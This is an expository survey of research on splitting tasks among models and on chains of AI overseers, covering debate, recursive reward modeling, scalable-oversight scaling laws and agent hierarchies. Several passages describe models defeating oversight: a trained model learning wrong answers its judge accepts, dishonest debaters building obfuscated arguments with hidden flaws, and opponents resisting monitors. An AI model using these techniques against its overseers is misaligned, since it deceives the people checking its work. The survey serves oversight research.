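| 0 | 0.55 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 0.51, so the judges did learn something from the arguments. The table is weak evidence that depth 2 beats depth 1. The system classified 34 of 49 claims correctly at depth 2 and 33 of 51 at depth 1, and Ought found no clear difference between them. Some depth-2 judges also had more text to read. The researchers chose the thresholds for passing a step separately for each depth after seeing the data, which inflates all three figures. Three other settings gave accuracies of 0.67, 0.59 and 0.55.

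Under the weakest-link rule, a claim is accepted only if every step passes, so the p^k calculation applies to checking. A depth-2 tree had 4.2 steps on average. If sound steps pass 81% of the time, independently of one another, only about 42% of true claims survive, which is the share Ought's system accepted. A single alert panel of judges can stop a false claim. With more steps, the system therefore tends to reject more true claims and accept fewer false ones. Ought was willing to make this tradeoff because it cared most about not accepting false claims.

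Some false claims misled judges who reasoned well, so extra judges would only have made the wrong verdict look more secure. One such claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom had graduated from college, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review and hard to condense into a 200-character rebuttal. Ought describes such claims as more than 60% likely to be true given the quotation alone, but less than 10% likely given the whole review.

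Another false claim passed because the judges overlooked a gap between the claim and the subclaims they were shown. The claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the politics was the reason for the excitement. The reviewer admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert probably couldn't point out the gap, because rebuttals had to be quotations and a quotation can't show that something is missing. Ought examined nine false claims that had passed under one setting and found that overlooked gaps of this kind had contributed to eight.

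Ought hoped to show that accuracy rises with depth, and eventually to check claims about whole collections of books. In a later comment on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), the researcher Wei Dai called the results not very conclusive and asked whether there had been any more. The next items on Ought's list of resources are a software library and a tutorial from 2022, both for programs that combine calls to language models.

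### Summaries of summaries of a book

OpenAI had meanwhile built a much larger tree of model calls. The GPT-3 models of the time could read only 2,048 tokens at once, while the novels in the training set averaged more than 100,000 words. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used a fixed program to cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary covered the book. This usually took three rounds after the passage summaries. Each call also included summaries of earlier parts of the book from the same level.

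People trained the model by writing and comparing summaries for single steps, which took them minutes, whereas reading a whole book took more than 12 hours. To test the model, the researchers had people read 40 popular books from 2020 and rate the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and about another 15% scored 5. A score of 6 is about the average for human-written summaries, according to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021).

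The summaries of full books scored clearly lower than those at any single step. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate at every level. People who rated a single step compared the summary only with its immediate input, so they would have approved a faithful summary of a false statement from a lower level. Only people who had read the book saw all the errors together. These readers may also have expected more of a summary, so the gap in scores does not measure accumulation precisely.

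Errors from the lower levels also made the upper levels harder to train. When the incoming summaries were less coherent, people agreed less about which of two outputs was better. Training on the whole tree was no better than training on only its first branch, and the last large model was worse than the one before. The researchers could not explain the decline or rule out a bug. Further training on the lowest level did generally improve the summaries one level up.

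Some of the errors came from reading a passage in isolation. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, and the model reported a proposal of marriage. It was an invitation to dance, which is clear only from the rest of the chapter. The higher-level calls read only summaries, so they treated the proposal as part of the story.

Omissions can happen in the same way. A summary of an early chapter in a mystery novel may leave out a detail that becomes important only at the end. Resentment between two characters may build through hints that are each too small to include in a chapter summary. Similarly, in the example of the 25 worn bearings, each engineer reasonably left out the one in their own district.

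Knowing the purpose of the work can help even when each call sees only its own passage. In a small test, Wu and colleagues added a question about the book to the prompt at every step of the tree. They judged 29 of 100 questions correctly answerable from the results, compared with 10 of 100 from ordinary summaries, though the whole tree has to run again for each question. The gain suggests that strict self-containment, which doesn't require a delegate to know what the work is for, leaves out useful information.

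### What isolation costs and what it protects

The book experiment had no comparison in which the same model saw everything, because no book fitted into its context. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) made that comparison using 1,200 short multiple-choice questions and a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. In one method, the model reasoned step by step in a single context. In another, it wrote and answered subquestions, also in a single context. In a third, called factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a separate context that did not contain the original question.

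| Method | Accuracy | Loss when the user suggests a wrong answer | Answers that change after a mistake in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 21.3 points | 9.6% |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 29.1 points | 28.7% |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 9.2 points | 33.6% |

Asking subquestions lowered the score almost not at all, and putting them in separate contexts lowered it by about four points, though the two methods also differ slightly in how the model draws up its subquestions. Sometimes the model wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original question. When it got no useful answer, it might ask the same subquestion again instead of rewriting it.

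Isolation also offers some protection against misleading cues. In one test, the user's message said they believed a particular wrong answer. A call that sees only "When was the band formed?" doesn't include that opinion, so accuracy fell much less with separate contexts. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies models that learn to delegate subproblems in this way. These models see fewer misleading cues, so they are less likely to learn a rule that fails on unfamiliar problems.

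The last column of the table can be read in two ways. Radhakrishnan and colleagues inserted mistakes to test whether the written reasoning was faithful, meaning that it reflected how the model reached its answer. If a mistake in the reasoning changes the answer, the model was probably using that reasoning, so checking the steps is a real check on how it reached the answer. But the same sensitivity means that a mistake in one piece is more likely to spoil the result. Errors in written reasoning don't affect a model that ignores it, but they do affect factored systems, so checking the pieces matters more in those systems.

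### Measuring the two kinds of error separately

Arithmetic can be split into steps without losing anything, so it isolates the effect of errors made within the steps. The research group EleutherAI had GPT-3 evaluate nested expressions either in one go or one operation at a time. At depths of one, two and three, the model got 66%, 39% and 17% of expressions right when working step by step, compared with 15%, 4% and 2% when answering directly. In another version, each function depended on several calls to a simpler one, and the model had to split the problem itself and combine the answers. Its accuracy at the three depths was 22%, 6% and 1%, still better than the direct answers, which were right 3% of the time at best.

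GPT-3 is long out of date, and a small modern model with voting made more than a million moves in the Towers of Hanoi without an error. Better models and redundancy can evidently make errors within individual pieces very rare, but errors that arise because no one sees the whole task need a different remedy.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate the two in a formula. Their system cuts a long text into chunks, gives each chunk to a worker model and has a manager model combine the reports. The share of the ideal score that it achieves is

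ρ(system) = ρ(task) × ρ(manager) × ρ(workers).

The first factor, ρ(task), is the share an ideal manager could achieve with the best possible reports, given the limits on what each report may contain. It falls below 1 when the answer depends on connections between chunks that those reports cannot convey. The second factor is the loss from giving the same reports to the real manager, and the third is the loss from using real workers.

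If the factors are 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, the system achieves 68% of the ideal score. Perfect workers would raise that to 86%, and making the manager perfect too would raise it to 90%. To exceed that, the developer has to split the task differently or let the reports include more information.

Xu and colleagues also prove that, for long enough texts, splitting the text into chunks must work better than giving all of it to a single model, on two assumptions. The first is that a single model's loss grows faster than linearly with the text's length, which their tests on long inputs broadly support. The second is that the loss per chunk stays below a fixed limit however many chunks there are. The proof depends mainly on this second assumption, which may fail if each chunk has connections to many others.

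In experiments with models from 2024 and texts of up to 128,000 tokens, smaller models that processed the text in chunks often beat GPT-4o reading it all at once. *Plan, divide, and conquer* (2026), a summary by Together AI, which took part in the research, lists retrieval, question answering and summarising as good candidates for splitting. Inferring who a character is in a long dialogue was a poor candidate, because a clue on the first page may make sense only alongside another on page 100.

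A bad brief can make a task look impossible to split. Suppose the system has to find the second-smallest number in a list, and one worker has 3, 8 and 9 while another has 5, 12 and 20. If the brief is to report the second-smallest number, the workers correctly report 8 and 12, and the manager cannot recover the right answer, 5. If the brief is to report the two smallest, they report 3, 8, 5 and 12, and the manager can easily find it. A failed experiment therefore shows only that one way of splitting the task failed.

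### Can anyone find the pieces in advance?

Yang and colleagues proved that any computable problem can be split recursively, but their proof does not help a manager find a good split before anyone has solved the problem. One prompt in *Recursive Language Models* (2025) has a planner find such a split in advance. The planner writes a set of self-contained questions and notes which of them depend on the answers to others. Each question goes word for word to a model that never sees the overall problem and receives only the earlier answers it needs. This works well if the planner has chosen the right questions.

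John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that people cannot divide up hard problems in general. He called his post a deliberately uncharitable account of his intuitions. Anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people, he wrote, knows how badly people divide up intellectual work, even when everyone means well. In one of his examples, a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve hires a lawyer who knows the law to write it. Wentworth would expect an owner who was also a lawyer to write a better contract.

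Wentworth accepted that some work divides well, as on an assembly line. He worried about projects such as making advanced AI safe, which contain a great many subproblems. Any one that doesn't split well could spoil the rest. The p^k argument applies again here, to the splits instead of the hand-overs. If each split independently has a 99% chance of being good, 200 splits are all good only 13% of the time.

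One engineer replied with an example from a former job. Sometimes the best solution to a laser problem was to change the algorithm. If one person had been assigned the laser and another the algorithm, neither would have seen that solution. Likewise, the best solution to a chip problem was sometimes to notice that the customer needed something else. The engineer's teams of ten succeeded because their members constantly explained things to one another, until their knowledge overlapped heavily. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have failed.

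Wentworth also cited the relay experiment. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless, and that eventually one player would ignore them and solve the whole problem alone. The published account only partly supports this, because the players on "Prize Strings" did build on earlier work.

Wei Dai questioned whether companies are a good guide, because economists mostly attribute the inefficiency of firms to conflicts of interest that copies of one well-meaning person would not have. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who broadly shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another commenter described a household that spent hours each week negotiating rules during the Covid pandemic, although its members trusted one another completely. They solved the problem by charging each person for the risk they brought home, which gave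 members the information they had lacked about how much each activity was worth to the others.

Shah pointed out that a firm has to teach its procedures to every employee, whereas a developer can train one AI model to follow an elaborate procedure and then copy it. Wentworth accepted this, and added that if the case for factored cognition depends on it, testing such procedures on people should be a high priority. Shah also suggested that a tree of 2^100 agents might be able to use methods that no human organization can. Wentworth was less convinced by this, replying that, as far as anyone can tell, the problems of bureaucracies get worse with size.

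He also described an error that a larger tree could make worse. Suppose a leaf ignores its task and reports that the root urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, each member passes it up, whether or not it is true. A huge tree would produce many such messages and the most persuasive would reach the top, so a larger tree would deliver a more persuasive one. This can happen even if no member has bad intentions.

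Wentworth's argument is weaker against a planner that can revise its plan. In the factored method that Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested, the model revised its list of subquestions after each round of answers, so it did not have to identify every piece at the start. But revision depends on reports that include unexpected findings. The person working on the laser would have to report that a different algorithm might remove the problem, even though the brief covered only the laser.

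## Chains of overseers: when each level checks the next

False or misleading reports reach the top of a hierarchy unless somebody checks them. An organization can add people to check reports, and more people to check the checkers, but whether the extra levels help depends on what they check. Several reviewers who read the same repair plan can catch mistakes that one would miss. But if each overseer only vouches for the next, one early mistake can make every later approval worthless.

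### Several reviewers of one plan

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared ways of organizing people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In their terms, a project in a hierarchy goes ahead only if every level approves it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough. Suppose each reviewer in the roads department approves 90% of good repair plans and 20% of bad ones, and reviewers err independently.

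| Arrangement | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 81% | 4% |
| Two reviewers, either can approve | 99% | 36% |
| Three reviewers, all must approve | 72.9% | 0.8% |
| Three reviewers, two must approve | 97.2% | 10.4% |

Each extra level in a hierarchy rejects most of the remaining bad plans but also a tenth of the remaining good ones. Two reviewers who overlook the same defects would approve more than 4% of bad plans.

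In a later paper, Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out how many levels are best. Let g be the chance that a reviewer approves a good project, and b the chance that a reviewer approves a bad one. After n levels, a share g^n of the good projects and b^n of the bad ones remain. Let L be the total loss at stake in the bad projects, divided by the total gain at stake in the good ones. The best number of levels is

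n = ln(L × ln b / ln g) / ln(g/b).

For the reviewers in the table, L = 1 gives 1.8, so two levels are best. If bad plans do ten times as much harm, the formula gives 3.3, and three levels are best. If they do a tenth of the original harm, it gives 0.3, and the department should approve every plan unread. Reviews also cost money, which lowers L in the full model and so reduces the best number of levels. A hierarchy saves some of this money because later reviewers never see the plans that earlier ones rejected.

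A single reviewer who makes many checks faces the same trade-off. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a person who questions a model's claim one detail at a time and rejects the claim as soon as a check fails. One of their examples is a conference schedule that should have no conflicts. Suppose it must meet 100 requirements and breaks one. An organizer who checks requirements at random needs about 300 checks to bring the chance of missing the conflict below 5%. But if she misreads 1% of sound entries as conflicts, a schedule with no conflicts has only a 5% chance of passing all 300 checks. If she misreads one in 10,000, its chance is 97%. Long reviews therefore need very reliable individual checks, as Ought's weakest-link rule did.

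### When each overseer vouches for the next

Suppose the head of the roads department wants to use an AI system that is too advanced for her to judge. She tests a simpler system, which tests a stronger one, which tests the one she wants. Each system is tested only once, so if the first test wrongly passes an untrustworthy system, she has no reason to believe the later results.

Suppose each overseer is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. Five overseers reviewing the same bad plan will all approve it only 0.03% of the time, but in a chain of five where each vouches for the next, at least one will be wrong 67% of the time.

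Jan Leike and colleagues published an early proposal for a chain of this second kind, recursive reward modeling, in 2018. A reward model learns to predict which outputs people would prefer, and its predictions then serve as scores for training another model. In the recursive version, simpler reward models help supervise more complex ones. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, point out that the method still needs correct labels at the lowest level and may pass errors from one stage to the next.

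Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how often such a chain would succeed. Scalable oversight means using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. In the nested version, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The researchers treated each step as a game between an overseer and an opponent who tries to defeat oversight, and rated the players with the Elo system from chess. An overseer with rating G beats an opponent with rating H with probability

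1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, while an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins 9% of the time.

A model's rating in a game depends on its general ability, for which Engels and colleagues used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. In the simplest case, each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating both as overseer and as opponent. Let D be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final model. Let A be the overseer's advantage, meaning how many points higher its rating is than that of an opponent with the same general ability. If the chain has n equal steps, each covers D/n points, and the probability that all of them succeed is

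[1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]^n.

The results for a gap of 1,200 points show how much depends on the overseer's advantage.

| Steps | No advantage | 400-point advantage | 800-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 12.5% | 75.1% |
| 7 | 0.01% | 18.9% | 83.1% |
| 20 | Practically zero | 7.1% | 75.5% |

Smaller steps are easier, but each one adds another chance to fail. With an 800-point advantage, even a tiny step fails about 1% of the time, so as steps are added, the falling chance that all k succeed (p^k) eventually outweighs the benefit of making each one easier. Without an advantage, a tiny step fails half the time, and adding steps only lowers the chance of overall success.

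To find the best number of steps, Engels and colleagues computed the product for each number from one to 20 and chose the number with the highest product. They also proved that a single step is best when the overseer has no advantage. When its advantage is very large, the best number approaches D × ln 10/400, or one step for every 174 points, which gives 6.9 for the gap in the table.

They then measured the ratings in four games and estimated how often the best chain would succeed across a gap of 400 points. The estimate was 51.7% for debate, in which the overseer judges between two models arguing for opposite answers. It was 13.5% for Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden opponent), 10.0% for finding faults planted in programs, and 9.4% for a role-play in which a monitor tries to contain an AI system. A debate judge who guesses is right half the time, so the debate figure is less impressive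 than it looks.

The best number of steps also depends on whether general ability helps overseers or opponents more. In debate, stronger models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge, so more steps helped as the gap grew. In the program game, ability helped opponents more than overseers. Two steps were best over a middle range of gaps, and one step was best for larger gaps. Stronger opponents did better in this game because more of their planted faults worked, though the working faults were no harder to detect.

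These percentages are not good forecasts of whether real oversight would succeed. The 14 models spanned only 274 points of general ability, so the result for a gap of 400 is an extrapolation. The researchers also prompted the opponents to resist oversight. A real model might not resist, or it might have been trained to resist and do so better than a prompted one.

Multiplying the steps' success probabilities also assumes that every failure is permanent. If someone could later expose a bad overseer and retest the models it had approved, the chain would have a correction rate, and its probability of success would not necessarily fall towards zero as steps are added. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the results for longer chains. They acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another in ways that compound or reduce errors.

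Even a good chain becomes risky if a developer has to repeat it. Suppose the whole procedure fails 10% of the time, any failure means permanent loss of control, and the developer runs it again for every new generation of models. After seven runs, the developer is more likely than not to have lost control.

### Errors that someone looks for

Training can make a model exploit its overseer's mistakes even if nobody asks it to. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) reports experiments in which one language model solved mathematics problems and another marked the answers. The marks kept rising as training continued, but the true accuracy soon peaked and then fell. The model had learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. The judge's error rate, if measured before training, would have been useless by the end, because the wrong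 answers were no longer a random sample.

Training with debate reduced this problem. In a debate, one model has an incentive to point out errors in the other's argument that the judge might miss. In the recursive form, the debaters break a claim into smaller claims, choose one to examine, and repeat this until they reach a statement simple enough for the judge to check. If the honest debater can always choose the branch with the flaw, the judge can evaluate a very large argument by reading only a small part of it.

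Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, weakened that hope when they tested debate with people arguing about physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate, which is known as the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is false, but the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of containing an error.

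Their example from formal logic shows how to build such an argument. Suppose the dishonest debater wants to defend F, which is false, and picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true. The debater then makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these two claims is false. If A is false, the first claim is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. Neither side knows whether A is true, so neither can tell which claim is false. By introducing more uncertain statements, the debater can keep splitting each claim, leaving exactly one false claim among four, then among eight, and after 20 rounds of splitting, among 1,048,576.

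Because the debater chose steps that could not all be true, the argument certainly contains an error. A judge who checked steps at random would still find an error rate of only about one in a million and might conclude that the argument was excellent. Applying the p^k calculation to any short sample of steps would lead to the same conclusion.

An honest argument may look as long and fragile as a dishonest one. In one honest argument about physics, the debaters had written about 30 statements with less than half of the tree complete. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a statement to side with the honest debater at the bottom of the tree. Barnes and Christiano found no reliable way to tell the two apart without checking most of the steps. They concluded that debate can support an argument only if the argument is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough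 to survive a few flaws. They thought many important decisions would have no such argument.

In the discussion of the post, a reader suggested that the honest debater could open a new debate about whether the argument was suspicious in this way. The reply was that this was the obvious next step, but an expert's reasons might be hard to defend. For example, a physicist may sense from experience that an approach will get messy without being able to prove it to a layperson.

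The trees in iterated amplification can have the same problem. If someone splits a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer, the tree may produce a wrong result that looks like a right one. Someone might have to unpack the whole tree to tell the two apart.

### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a debate design that does not require the honest side to find the flaw, since it may be unable to. One model, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, assigns probabilities to the subclaims, separately and in combination. The prover then picks a subclaim and marks its probability as too high or too low. The models repeat this process with the chosen subclaim until they reach a question that a person can judge.

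Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. In ordinary recursive debate, an opponent who has to choose one subclaim to attack will usually pick a true one. The estimator can instead give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true while saying that they cannot all be true, which implies that the main claim is false.

The prover has to show that one of the numbers is wrong to score. If it picks a subclaim at random and calls the estimate too low, it gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time, so its average gain is zero. A prover that cannot find the flaw therefore has no way to gain from hiding it.

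Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average over questions, an estimator can keep any dishonest prover's gains very small without much more computing power than the prover has. To win, an honest prover must know the answers to all the subquestions its argument raises. Its argument must also be stable, meaning that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number.

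They give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds do. To overturn the majority, someone would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. The claim that a 44-tonne lorry can use every one of 100 bridges depends on all 100 ratings. If each rating had a 1% chance of error and no two were ever wrong together, the claim would be certain to be false, so ρ is 100.

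The protocol needs the stability condition to be useful, but not to be safe. An estimator can defeat a false argument whether or not the argument is stable, but the protocol may also reject a true claim whose only known arguments are fragile. The protocol is therefore still subject to the limit that Barnes and Christiano found, but it ensures that the remaining errors are mostly rejections of true claims. For precise claims such as mathematical proofs, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs and reserving debate for questions of evidence.

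Here too, depth adds work, because the difference in reward between honest and dishonest play shrinks by a factor of ρ at each level. A developer therefore needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful training signal from d levels. With ρ = 4, that is 64 debates for three levels and about a million for ten. The estimator's work also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level, so each claim can have only a few. The guarantee is an average over many questions, and it assumes that the human judgments at the bottom are right.

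Three of the authors found an error in the original theorem, and the July 2026 version uses a corrected definition of stability. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but constructing it this way requires the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter. A developer would have to hope that ordinary training produces a good estimator.

Guan and Hou tried this with Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about long reading passages. Training did not work. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward remained near or below zero. In one published example, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou conclude that rewards that favour honesty in theory may not produce it in practice. They also say that their models were small and their debates shallow, and they did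 not test whether the protocol resists obfuscation. The experiment mainly shows that models must be able to split a claim sensibly before this kind of debate can begin.

### Judging the critique instead of the work

Another way to help a weak overseer is to have someone criticise the work, someone else criticise the critique, and so on, until the overseer has an easier question to decide. The head of the roads department may be unable to check a bridge design, but she might be able to tell whether a critic of the design has misquoted the load limit.

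*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports that critiquing critiques helped people in experiments with both human and AI work. It suggests that higher levels of criticism shift attention from details to general principles, which makes judging easier even though there is more to read. Each critique also gives the next reviewer a structure to work with. Experiments using only AI models were less encouraging. The paper recommends training models to identify critical errors more accurately, instead of just adding up the verdicts from lower levels. It does not settle how many levels are worth having.

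When each level of critique moves further from the details, later critics can miss an error in those details. If the first critic overlooks a misplaced decimal point, later critics won't find it by discussing only the critique, so at least one of them has to check the design itself.

The overseer also needs a minimum level of ability. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer. On programming, logic and mathematics tasks, debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. The judges that benefited included Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each paired with a stronger model from the same developer. A chain that starts with the most trusted overseer may therefore fail at its first step if that overseer is too weak to follow the argument.

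### Overseers who expect the model to be right

Human overseers often know that a model is usually right, which can make them less likely to notice its errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who knew that the model they were checking was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first of two studies, 192 participants discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of them correctly. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This improved their accuracy on questions the model got wrong, but gave no advantage overall.

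In the second study, participants could research the model's answers online, and some also received the model's advice on how to check them. The research made both groups more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong, but did not make them reliably better at finding errors.

An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues had more encouraging results, with people and a model doing better together than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that this improvement may have had little to do with oversight. People could answer the questions they knew and accept the model's answers to the rest. On factual questions, those who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Dividing the questions this way helps only while people know things that the model does not, so it becomes less useful as models improve.

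Deference also weakens a hierarchy of reviewers. Suppose that half the time, the second reviewer in the roads department accepts the first one's approval without reading the plan, and otherwise reviews it properly. The two then approve 12% of bad plans, three times as many as when both read every plan that reaches them.

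## What extra levels cost and what they buy

An extra level adds a hand-over where something can go wrong, so it needs to bring some other benefit. Williamson's model of the firm has an optimal number of levels, and so do the chains of overseers that Engels and colleagues modelled. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, September 2026) looks for the optimal number in a tree of AI agents that gather information. In this model, extra levels lose findings but keep errors from reaching the agent at the top.

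### Why one agent working alone delivers the most

Suppose an agent has to collect findings from N inspection files. It can read them all itself (the flat arrangement) or split them among sub-agents that each return a summary. With k tiers of agents, the bottom tier reads files and every tier above it reads summaries. If every agent handles the same number of items, b, then N = b^k.

The model assumes that a finding survives a summary of b items with probability

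r(b) = C × b^(−d).

C is the chance that an item survives when it is the only one. The exponent d, which is not the depth here, controls how quickly that chance falls as more items compete for space. A finding goes through k summaries, counting the final answer, so it reaches the end with probability

(C × b^(−d))^k = C^k × (b^k)^(−d) = C^k × N^(−d).

Multiplying by N gives the expected number of findings in the final answer, C^k × N^(1−d).

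The fan-out cancels out. Smaller groups lose fewer findings to crowding at each summary, but the findings go through more summaries, and the total loss from crowding is the same. The number of tiers matters only through C^k, which shrinks with each added tier if C is below 1.

Sub-agents also have to understand their briefs. A finding at the bottom of k tiers depends on k − 1 briefs, so if a sub-agent understands its brief with probability m, the expected number of findings becomes

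C^k × m^(k−1) × N^(1−d).

A flat agent writes no briefs and summarises only once, so it delivers the most.

This result depends on how the formula relates the length of a list to the findings lost from it. If agents lost findings only from lists of more than eight items, a tree with a fan-out of eight would deliver every finding except those lost to misunderstood briefs, and a flat agent would deliver fewer. He considers this case, but the agents in the data lost findings even from very short lists.

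### Three measured numbers

The estimates of C and d come from 600 records of research agents searching the web. For C, a search result counted as surviving if the agent's next message or tool call included its web address or the distinctive words of its title. In the 550 searches that returned just one result, the agent carried it forward 57.1% of the time, so C = 0.571. With five or more results, the share was about a third, however long the list.

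An agent can also become less likely to use a result later, as the context fills. To measure this, He tracked whether an agent ever used each of 98,768 web addresses. When the agent had one to three more pages to open, it used 6.3% of the addresses that had arrived when the context held 5 to 15, but 1.3% of those that had arrived when it held more than 250. Comparing addresses with the same number of openings left keeps long, difficult searches from distorting the result. The best fit, d = 0.34, means that an agent with four times as many sources uses about 2.5 times as many.

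The value of m comes from 1,012 runs of five multi-agent systems. Cemri and colleagues had labelled these runs for their taxonomy of failures. Runs with more hand-overs were more likely to show misalignment between agents. The increase fits a model in which about one brief in 16 goes wrong, so m = 0.939. But nearly all the evidence for the increase comes from one of the systems.

Each extra tier therefore multiplies the yield by 0.571 × 0.939, or 0.536. Two tiers deliver about 54% as much as a flat agent, and three deliver 29%.

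### What the root gains

A flat agent reads N raw items, any of which may be wrong. With k tiers, the root reads only N^(1/k) summaries. This matters because a sub-agent's context disappears when it finishes, while the root's lasts for the whole task. Deleting an item from the root's context also takes a lot of computation, because the language model has to reprocess all the text after it. The model by He therefore treats any error that reaches the root as permanent.

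Let ε now be the chance that an item the root reads is wrong. Every item the root reads is correct with probability (1 − ε)^(N^(1/k)). He multiplies the yield by this probability and looks for the number of tiers that maximizes the product. The figures below are for 125 inspection files and ε = 2%.

| Tiers | Items the root reads | Findings delivered | Chance that the root reads nothing wrong | Product |
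|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 13.8 | 8% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 11.2 | 7.4 | 80% | 5.9 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.0 | 90% | 3.6 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 93% | 2.0 |

Two tiers are best. The second tier keeps more than 100 items from reaching the root, but the third keeps out only six more and loses almost half of the remaining findings. For the same reason, the best number of tiers grows very slowly with the size of the task. At the same error rate, it is three for 10,000 findings and four for a million. For the coding-agent sessions He studied, it is two in a typical session and three in the largest 1%.

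### How the optimum moves

The value of C is probably too low for a hierarchy. It describes how an agent treats search results, many of which are irrelevant and can be ignored without loss. A parent is also likely to read a report it requested from a sub-agent more carefully than a list of search hits. If each extra tier kept 90% of the findings instead of 54%, three tiers would be slightly better than two for the 125 files.

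The model also assumes that a flat agent reads everything, but agents working alone skipped much of the material in the experiment by Smyth and colleagues. Agents that had to delegate reported more of the planted defects than those working alone, although the model predicts about half as many. The claim that a flat agent delivers the most appears to be wrong, at least for reviewing documents.

A larger problem is that the model, like the p^k calculation, assumes any one error is fatal. Suppose instead that each wrong item reduces the value of the answer by a share h, so that the chance in the fourth column becomes (1 − hε)^(N^(1/k)). For the 125 files, two tiers are then better than one only if h is above 27%. For a list of bridges that need repair, where one false entry does little harm, a flat agent would be the better choice.

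The model assumes a summary is as likely to be wrong as a single file, even though each summary covers 11 files when there are two tiers. At the other extreme, a summary might repeat every error in the files below it. The root would then avoid errors only if all 125 files were right, which has a probability of 8% however many tiers there are. Between these extremes, an error might be passed up only if the finding that contains it is kept. The 11 summaries would contain about 31 findings in total, and the root would avoid errors 53% of the time. The table shows the product of yield and reliability in each case.

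| Tiers | A summary is as reliable as one file | Errors travel with surviving findings | A summary inherits every error beneath it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 0.3 |

Two tiers remain best in the middle case, but a flat agent is best if summaries inherit every error in the files they cover. The flat agent overtakes two tiers when a summary of 11 files is about eight times as likely to be wrong as one file. He did not measure how often summaries are wrong, so it is unclear which column is closest to the truth. Sub-agents can also add errors, which would favour the flat agent further.

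### Problems that need deep recursion

Depth matters much more in the theory of Yang and colleagues, which concerns what a model can compute with a limited context if it makes no mistakes. Suppose the context holds S tokens. Without delegating, a model can carry out a computation of roughly S steps, and at most about S². With a fixed number of levels, it can solve any problem that needs about S units of memory, however long that takes. With unlimited levels, it can solve problems that take on the order of 2^S steps.

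A single agent that regularly summarises its own notes can do as much as a tree with a fixed number of levels. So in principle, the two or three levels that He recommends add no computing power beyond what summarising provides. The exponential gain requires the number of levels to grow with the problem, and that number may approach 2^S.

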